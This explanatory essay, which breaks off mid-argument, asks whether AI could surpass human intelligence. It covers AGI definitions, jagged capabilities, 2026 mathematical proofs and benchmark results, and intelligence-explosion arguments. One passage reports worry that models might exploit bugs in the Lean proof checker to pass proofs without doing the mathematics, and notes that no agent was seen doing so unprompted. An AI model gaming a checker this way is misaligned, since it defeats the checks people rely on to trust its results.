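# Could AI overtake human intelligence, and why does the unpredictability of AI research worry the public?

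## What would it mean for AI to overtake human intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that takes thought when people do it, such as translating a text, diagnosing an illness or proving a theorem. The idea that such systems might become more intelligent than their makers is almost as old as the electronic computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing raised it in a lecture in 1951. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, took it up in a 1965 paper about machines that could design better machines. Many of the largest AI organisations now treat human-level AI as a target for the next decade, so the question has become practical. It is also hard to pin down, because "more intelligent than people" can be read narrowly enough to describe a pocket calculator or broadly enough to describe something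 nobody has built.

### How current models get their abilities

Today's leading AI systems are built on neural networks, which are very large webs of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a "weight". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, explains how developers make such a network. They first run it through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model has to predict the next fragment of text, and whenever its prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next attempt slightly better. This stage, called pretraining, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

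Next, in post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and reward outputs that people prefer and solutions that a computer can check, such as a correct sum or a program that runs. Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps before answering, and they do better on hard problems when given more computing time for those steps.

An agent is a model of this kind connected to tools, so it can do things that a chatbot can only explain, such as booking a flight. Software called scaffolding gives the model a web browser, a memory and control of a computer. The user states a goal. The model then proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action.

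Engineers choose a model's data, rewards and network size rather than writing in its abilities by hand, and then test it to find out what it can do. The model may therefore have abilities that nobody has noticed yet. Deciding exactly what to compare with a person is also harder than it looks. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, argue for testing the whole system, including its tools. They admit that this awkwardly makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

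### Four things "overtake" can mean

In the least demanding sense, AI overtakes human intelligence when a machine does better than a typical person at one task. Machines did this long ago. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) note that people once regarded feats of memory and arithmetic, now trivial for a machine, as hallmarks of human intelligence.

Beating the best experts at one task is much harder, but computers have done that too. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which could only play the board game Go, beat a leading champion of that game.

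Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly all the cognitive tasks people can do. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than the best humans at practically all cognitive work. Most of the worry and confusion about AI overtaking human intelligence concerns these two ideas.

The four can overlap, so AI can do superhuman work before it reaches AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, points out that current models are already superhuman in many respects, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks when it arrives. AGI arrives only once AI's weakest ability is good enough, and by then its strongest may have been far ahead of people for years.

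Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that AI systems well short of artificial general intelligence could still pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biology and persuasion. Their paper, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was written at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

### What the published definitions would count as success

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Definitions have multiplied since, and they differ on what a machine would have to do to qualify.

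Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most mathematical one. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned that phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, which may be a person, a dog or a program. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, each with its own rewards for good behaviour. V is the total reward the agent can expect in one environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment in E. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

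Legg and Hutter give simple environments the most weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts, as a mark of intelligence. Deep Blue scores very low because it excels in one environment and is useless in the rest. They rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have worked well.

On this measure, AI overtakes a person when its Υ is higher than the person's, and nothing special happens at the human level. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, though, because K is uncomputable, meaning that no procedure can work it out in every case, so testers would have to approximate. The choice of weights is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as the foundation. A more practical problem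 is that the work people care about, such as running a hospital, needs a long description and so gets little weight. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, mention that counting only tasks of present and future human interest might fix this, but a strict version of that rule would void many of the theory's guarantees.

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares AI systems with people instead of using the universal measure. It grades a system on how well it performs and how general it is. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, an "Emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The grades are based on what a system could do, whether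 or not anyone has put it to use.

Success therefore comes in degrees. A system can be Superhuman and narrow, like AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the structure of proteins, or it can be Emerging and general. The scheme's main weakness is that its second axis has only two values, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead.

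The best-known definition of superintelligence, from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a mind whose thinking far outperforms that of people in "virtually all domains of interest" (repeated in Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). An AI that only matched people, or far outperformed them in only a few fields, would not meet this definition.

The definition does not specify which humans AI must surpass. Genewein and colleagues set a standard about as demanding as anyone has. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish perhaps ten times faster. The hypothetical experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

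Companies often prefer an economic test. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has had a charter since 2018 that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", in the wording that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes. This sounds concrete until someone has to say which work is valuable and how much of it is "most". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, a remark reported in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

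Economic wording also makes it easy to confuse three separate events: a system with the ability exists somewhere, the system comes into wide use, and the economy visibly changes. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both predictions could be right.

### One scale or many abilities

This would be simpler if intelligence were one quantity, like height, but psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether it is. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, g, to explain it. In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary abilities instead, including verbal comprehension, spatial visualisation and reasoning. Howard Gardner later went further and argued for separate intelligences,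 including musical and bodily ones. Many psychologists now accept a hierarchy with g at the top and more specialised abilities below, which Legg and Hutter present as a way to keep both views.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines the same question in machines, treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI) as the tests. Across 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the 40–60% typical of people. The figure is high partly because later models tend to be better at everything, and it fell to 77% when that trend was removed.

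The single factor also seems to explain less among newer models. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason step by step arrived. These groups are so small that the decline is weak evidence at most.

Even a perfect general factor would show only that models which are good at one thing are good at others *compared with other models*. Every model could still beat people at algebra and lose to them at counting the chairs in a photograph. Researchers call such a profile "jagged", and it has several causes. Computers can read whole books in seconds and make exact copies of what they have learned, which no person can do. Post-training works best where a machine can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Language models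 have also had surprising trouble with spelling, because they take in text as chunks rather than letters.

Training can also teach a model a skill while leaving gaps in the abilities beneath it. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) demonstrates this in an artificial task with two layers. The lower layer computes sums from a board of records, and the upper layer uses one of those sums to set the odds for the next board. A network that learned the upper layer had only a patchy grasp of the lower one, and the gaps explained part of its failures. One artificial task cannot explain the uneven competence of commercial models, but it shows how a system can look competent overall and still fail on particular inputs.

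Jaggedness is what makes the choice of definition matter so much. Take an invented system, and suppose that testers have ranked it against a representative sample of adults:

| Ability | Share of adults the system outperforms |
|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 99% |
| Writing computer code | 99% |
| Factual knowledge | 99% |
| Reading and writing | 95% |
| Planning a long project | 60% |
| Interpreting images | 30% |
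| Learning a new skill on the job | 20% |

Whether the invented system has reached AGI depends on the definition. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The invented system qualifies because it reaches that level in five of its seven abilities. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties and hold that a system that lags behind people in even one of them cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Since the invented system lags in two abilities, it does not meet their standard. Both papers came out of Google DeepMind in 2026, and Shane Legg co-wrote each.

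The mean of the seven figures is about 72%, a respectable score that hides both the very strong results and the very weak ones.

The choice of comparison group can also change the answer. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, while the Levels of AGI scheme uses skilled adults. An AI that reads X-rays would be measured against a median person who doesn't know what to look for under the first standard, and against a working radiologist under the second. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts about machines that could do most jobs as well as "a typical human", one respondent replied that they could not say what a typical human was.

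A second, hypothetical system outperforms 55% of adults at everything in the table. It counts as AGI under either reading, yet it would not excel at anything and would probably alarm few people. The jagged system fails the stricter test but could do far more good or harm. Whether a machine counts as AGI is therefore a poor guide to how much it will matter. To know what to expect from AI, people need its whole profile and some idea of how that profile will change.

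### Direction, extent and pace

That change can be unpredictable in its direction, extent and pace. Direction is which capabilities and methods research produces. Next year's research might improve the invented system's eyesight, or only its already excellent mathematics. Extent is how far those capabilities and methods go. The system's ability to learn on the job might eventually pass the human median, or it might stall below it. Pace is how soon they arrive. Passing the human median might take eighteen months or thirty years.

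In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could not say which new AI capabilities would emerge or whether developers would fix the existing weaknesses. They thought it plausible that progress up to 2030 would level off, continue at its recent rate or speed up dramatically.

Pace, extent and direction are separate questions in arguments about the future of AI. Two researchers can agree that superintelligence is possible but differ by decades on when it will arrive, which is a dispute about pace. Someone who thinks it will never arrive is making a claim about extent, which a list of recent breakthroughs can't refute by itself. Direction gets the least attention, although it determines which jobs, defences and kinds of expertise AI reaches first.

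## Where has AI already passed people, and where has it not?

AI's real profile in December 2026 is as uneven as the invented one. AI is strongest in mathematics, where in the autumn it settled problems that no specialist who tried them had been able to settle. The same systems still misread pictures that most people find easy, and they usually do a freelancer's job worse than the freelancer does.

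### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Research mathematics allows a clear comparison between AI and experts, because no expert has solved its open problems and a computer can often check a solution. Many of the new proofs are written in Lean, a programming language in which every step must be exact enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check.

The most famous result concerns prime numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number x, about one number in every ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis which implies that the number of primes up to n never differs from this rule's prediction by much more than the square root of n. The rule predicts about 78,630 primes up to one million, and there are 78,498. The difference of roughly 130 is well below 1,000, the square root of one million. But the hypothesis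 covers every n, so no amount of counting could prove it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. A day later the communities around Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two separate tools to confirm that the code proved the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement, and they ran it through several independent checking programs.

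The checking was this thorough because AI models had become very good at finding bugs, including bugs in Lean's kernel, and some people wondered whether a model might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes writing one of the checkers for this reason, but has seen no AI agent try this unless somebody asked it to. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observes that several AI results have had to be retracted, but so far none that had a Lean certificate.

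AI's share of the credit varies. Alpöge guided the search for months and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). OpenAI's release of 6 October, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, involved far less human help. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

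One of those manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximation. For example, a host might want to split a thousand guests between two rooms so as to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. No known fast method always finds the best split, but a standard one separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best split would. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as a huge family of problems that seem to have no fast solution. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She called the construction "some alien craziness" and found the paper unreadable without AI help.

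In November AI settled VP versus VNP, a question about two numbers computed from a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, both are sums of products, one for each way of picking one entry from every row and column, but half of the determinant's terms have minus signs. A 20-by-20 table gives more than two quintillion terms. Thanks to the minus signs, a standard method finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. Nobody found such a shortcut for the permanent, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists.

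Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November that Valiant was right. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives Anthropic's bound. Anyone who computes the permanent of an n-by-n table with additions and multiplications needs at least

$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

of them for large n, where c is some positive constant. That outgrows every fixed power of n. It is still far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known method, a gap that Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out, so the true cost remains unknown. An internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's proof and wrote the 70-page paper, and the company's researchers helped with the presentation (Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*).

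The latest result is in topology, the study of shapes that one may stretch but not tear. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any smooth space that can be stretched into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere can also be stretched into it smoothly, with no creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's six papers of 4 December disprove the conjecture by constructing a sphere for which this fails, and that the proof checker Lean accepted the central theorem. OpenAI gave two proofs, one that uses monopoles and one that builds on "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison helped to invent as a research mathematician. Only the monopole proof has a Lean version so far, and in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) invited readers to set their own AIs to work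 on the lasagna one.

Matrix multiplication shows how quickly AI can advance. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the school method, and researchers have competed since 1969 to lower the exponent. Between 1990 and 2024 they lowered it from about 2.376 to 2.371. An OpenAI model brought it to 2.25 in October 2026, and in November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the best possible for methods built from arithmetic operations. Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had been prepared for the exponent to fall again or stay the same, but had never considered that it might be proved optimal.

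AI also fails at most of the hard problems people give it. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems for the October release, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made publishable progress on roughly 9%. Any human mathematician would do far worse on the same list, but the figure is useful because the announcements include only the successes.

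The biggest problem still open is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Fortnow's example is a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime, by person or machine, because the field has no good approach for AI to build on. A reader objected that AI may soon do centuries' worth of research in months, so Fortnow is in effect betting that people would fail for centuries too. That objection is serious after this autumn, but extra research time helps only if some approach leads to the answer.

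In a less famous case, AI extended a human idea. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, which x = 3 and y = 5 satisfy. Its rank measures, roughly, how many independent solutions in fractions it has, and nobody knows yet whether ranks have an upper limit. AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

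People are also still better than AI at explaining proofs. After OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow certain searches must be, two computer scientists wrote simpler versions of the argument. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recommends that readers start with one of these. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the proof's ideas.

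### From exam questions to paid work

Outside mathematics, the evidence comes mostly from benchmarks. Models did very badly on three of the best-known ones at launch. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, does not:

| Test | What the score counts | Best score at launch | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Correct answers to expert-level questions | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% |
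| ARC-AGI-3 | Success in unfamiliar games | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects done at least as well as by a paid professional | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) collected questions from specialists in many fields and kept those that the leading models of the time got wrong, which guaranteed low starting scores. Claude later scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude had tools and the models tested at launch did not, but tools alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise. The score doesn't show what percentage of people Claude outperforms, because no single person could answer questions across all these fields, though a specialist might still beat Claude within one of them.

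*ARC-AGI-3*, from the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), tests something closer to learning on the spot. The player gets a small game with no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game, so even a perfect score only puts a machine level with them. Claude scored 79%, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Eight months earlier, no leading model had reached 1%.

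The Remote Labor Index is the most useful of the three for judging AI at work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents the briefs from real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and people compared the results. The comparison is therefore with a professional in that trade, not a typical adult. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, so the professional's work was still better in nearly six projects out of ten. That is roughly double the score of recent strong models, since Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Freelance projects also come with a brief and a defined deliverable, which much of an ordinary job does not.

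### Persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems changed minds more effectively than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are useful evidence because people may tell a researcher they have changed their mind just to be polite, but they are less likely to give money for that reason. The result puts AI past experts in a skill that people tend to think of as social. However, it applies to people who are already in a conversation, and a campaigner also has to get strangers to start one.

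### Mistakes on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published in November, tests AI on 544 questions that people find easy. The researchers wrote them starting from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, the average fell to 86%.

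Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text, presumably because more reasoning doesn't make up for misreading the image.

An accuracy of 97% is usually good enough for a single question, but it can be too low for a task with many steps. If an agent got each step right 97% of the time, and its errors were independent and never repaired, it would finish a hundred-step task without a mistake about one time in twenty. Real agents can do better because they notice and fix some of their errors, but the way errors accumulate helps explain how a system can prove deep theorems and still botch a long, ordinary job.

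Models also differ in how often they guess when they lack an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions and measures, among those a model fails to answer correctly, how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In tests from October and November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates compare models with each other, not with people, but the spread suggests that developers can reduce frequent guessing.

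### Why a score can be too high or too low

A model can score well on a test because it has already seen the questions. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming skill, used real bugs from public software projects, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the test had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that many of the automatic checks it audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*), so scores could understate a model's skill as well as overstate it.

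Testers also tend to measure what is easy to mark. A computer can tell in seconds whether a program passes its tests, but not whether the code is clear or fits the rest of the project. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the coding company Cognition, goes further by measuring whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in Anthropic's comparison on this test, at 49.1%. Scores in mathematics deserve more trust because a valid proof is most of what a mathematician wants, but they are a poor guide to fields where quality is a matter of judgement.

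Scores can also depend on the software around the model. The same model, Astra, scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 100% with another. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, which were tested under the same conditions as that run. The higher score is better evidence of what the model can do once someone has built suitable software for it, so it is more relevant to anyone worried about what AI might soon be capable of.

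Public scores can also lag behind the state of the art, because companies test their best systems before they sell them. OpenAI's October proofs and Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP both came from models that the companies had not released, so anyone judging only by the models on sale would have underestimated both companies.

### The four thresholds in December 2026

AI has passed the typical person at so many single tasks that the exceptions are now more informative. They mostly involve images or work that requires a correct answer every time.

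AI has also passed the best experts at some tasks, and this is where the most changed in 2026. Its earlier wins in chess and Go were in closed games with fixed rules. The VP ≠ VNP proof is original research in a field where the best specialists had been stuck for decades, and the persuasion results extend AI's lead to a skill with no fixed rules.

Whether AI has reached AGI depends on the definition. Genewein and colleagues define it as performing at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and there is a good case that the best systems do. This is hard to settle because most of these tests compare models with specialists, or with nobody, rather than with a median adult. Burnell and colleagues require a system to have no weak faculties, and the best systems fail that standard because of their errors in visual perception.

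No public AI system is a superintelligence, since even the one with the best score on the Remote Labor Index does worse than an ordinary paid professional on most projects.

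## Could AI pass people in everything, and could it speed up its own development?

AI's present weaknesses could be temporary, or there could be things that machines will never do well. The main arguments about this are older than today's models, and the best of them do not depend on the latest model's test scores. They have become more urgent because AI now does some AI research, which may help it overcome its weaknesses sooner than people could fix them alone.

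### Why human intelligence is probably not the limit

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the case for superintelligence into three premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails:

1. Equivalence: people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Extension: that AI will soon lead to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
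3. Amplification: AI of that kind will soon lead to superintelligence, which for Chalmers means at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Soon" here means within decades, but he allows centuries for the first step. He also assumes in each premise that nothing such as a nuclear war or a ban intervenes.

Chalmers's main argument for equivalence starts from the premise that the brain is a machine. Every organ of the body seems to be one, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and there is no biological reason to exempt the brain. Engineers can in principle simulate such a system closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and a simulation that behaved as a human brain does would be human-level AI.

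Philosophers have disputed every step of this argument. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that human thought goes beyond what any computer can do, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that people do not think by manipulating symbols according to rules. Chalmers replies that an AI doesn't have to be a conventional program. Penrose thinks the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, but those are physical, so engineers could use them too. Dreyfus allowed that thought might arise below the level of symbols, in networks of simple units, which is a fair description of the neural networks behind today's models.

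John Searle and Ned Block made a different objection, that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. A machine that designs a better vaccine or weapon changes the world whether or not it understands what it has done.

The remaining objection is that some nonphysical part of the mind steers the brain and no engineer could copy it. Chalmers has some sympathy for the idea that consciousness is nonphysical, but he finds little evidence that anything nonphysical steers the brain.

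His second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. This argument is weaker because evolution may have needed enormous luck. We can infer little about the odds from our own existence, because intelligent observers exist only where evolution succeeded. The brain argument avoids this problem, but it shows only that human-level AI is possible, not how long it will take.

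For the second premise, Chalmers asks whether the method that produces human-level AI can be improved. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the process to get a genius. Developers can refine machine learning, though, by improving the algorithm, adding data or training for longer, and they have been doing all three for years.

AI could still fail to surpass people if human intelligence were at or near the maximum possible. That would be a strange coincidence, because a human brain has to fit through a birth canal, run on about 20 watts and learn everything within one lifetime, and a data centre has none of these limits. AI has also passed the human level in chess, Go and parts of mathematics with no sign of a barrier there.

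Even an AI that only equalled a good researcher would have an advantage, because its owner could copy it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated how many copies one company could run. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens (chunks of text) a day, and models use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person up to a working day. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ, although the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an expert-level model would cost no more to run than current ones, which may be optimistic.

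### What today's systems may be missing

Someone can accept all of this and still doubt that current methods will produce AI that passes people in everything. One common reason is that people learn what "heavy" and "fragile" mean by lifting and dropping things, so a system that has learned mainly from text and pictures may have only a limited understanding of the physical world. The errors that leading models make on easy images give this doubt some support.

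But engineers can connect a model to cameras and robots. Giving it enough experience is harder. Models could learn from centuries of writing on the internet, but a robot has to gather its own experience of handling objects, one attempt at a time. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about biology, where progress may depend on real-world feedback that is slow, noisy or expensive. So the lack of a body looks more like a delay than a permanent limit.

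The other missing ability that critics often mention is learning on the job. A new employee improves every week, but a model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it keeps what it learns on a project only in its notes, which it may use badly. This could be one reason why models that do so well on exams still do worse than freelancers on most projects.

Developers can work around this by putting the experience from many projects into another round of post-training, which gives every copy of the model the lesson at once. No human workforce can match that. But nobody has shown that periodic retraining can fully replace the way a person learns a job, so this limitation remains one of the better reasons to think that AGI in the strict sense needs a new idea.

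Many AI researchers recently doubted that current approaches would be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

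The survey is now a poor guide to what experts believe, because it came out before AI had proved any famous conjecture or done well on the hardest exams. Still, these advances do not prove the respondents wrong. The question was about scaling up existing approaches, and developers have also changed the approach. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeeded. That method existed in 2024, but it was new, and respondents may not have agreed on whether it counted as "current". The survey is evidence that bigger models alone would not be enough, but not that researchers would fail to find what else is needed.

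### Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world at roughly the speed of earlier general-purpose technologies. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. In their view, people owe their power much more to tools and institutions than to intelligence alone, and many important tasks have limits that extra intelligence can't remove. For example, the accuracy of an election forecast is limited because voters may not have made up their minds.

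O'Donovan and colleagues think most AI researchers see their field in a similar way. In the summer of 2024, they asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and only 3% named a risk to humanity's existence. Misuse, misinformation and jobs all came up more often. But a researcher who expects superhuman AI might still worry most about fraud, so the answers don't show how far researchers believe AI will go.

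Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time, factories need specialised materials and regulators need convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that an economy can't reorganise as fast as a model improves.

Their argument is weaker as reassurance, for two reasons. First, practical limits can slow protection more than harm. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and inject it into one person at a time. Second, the limits are unusually weak in AI research, so AI could speed up its own development even if it changes hospitals slowly. Most of the research happens on computers, many results are easy to measure, and the companies that build the models are also the first to use them.

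### How AI could speed up AI research

I. J. Good made the classic argument that AI could speed up its own development in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

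Chalmers makes the same argument for his third premise, and he notes that it depends on the assumption that each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% improvement allowed only a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, machines would keep improving themselves forever but never get more than about 21% above where they began.

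Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published a version at the opposite extreme in 1996. In it, human-level AIs take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but research usually gets harder as it goes on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples from AI itself, such as deleting duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that researchers have already made and can't repeat.

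The outcome therefore depends on whether the AI workforce grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research. In a simple model of this, the stock of chips is fixed and only software improves, meaning the algorithms, data and code that determine how much a company gets from its chips. Software allows the fastest feedback because a company can use an improved AI model for research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

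Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, that its monthly research output rises in proportion to software quality, and that the first doubling of quality takes 12 months.

With r = 2, each doubling of quality needs about 1.41 times as much work as the one before. But the workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the job takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or about 71%, as long. With r = 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much work. The workforce has still only doubled, so the job takes about 35% longer. In general, each doubling lasts

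$$2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

times as long as the previous one.

| Doubling of software quality | Months if r = 2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 16 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 29 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 39 |

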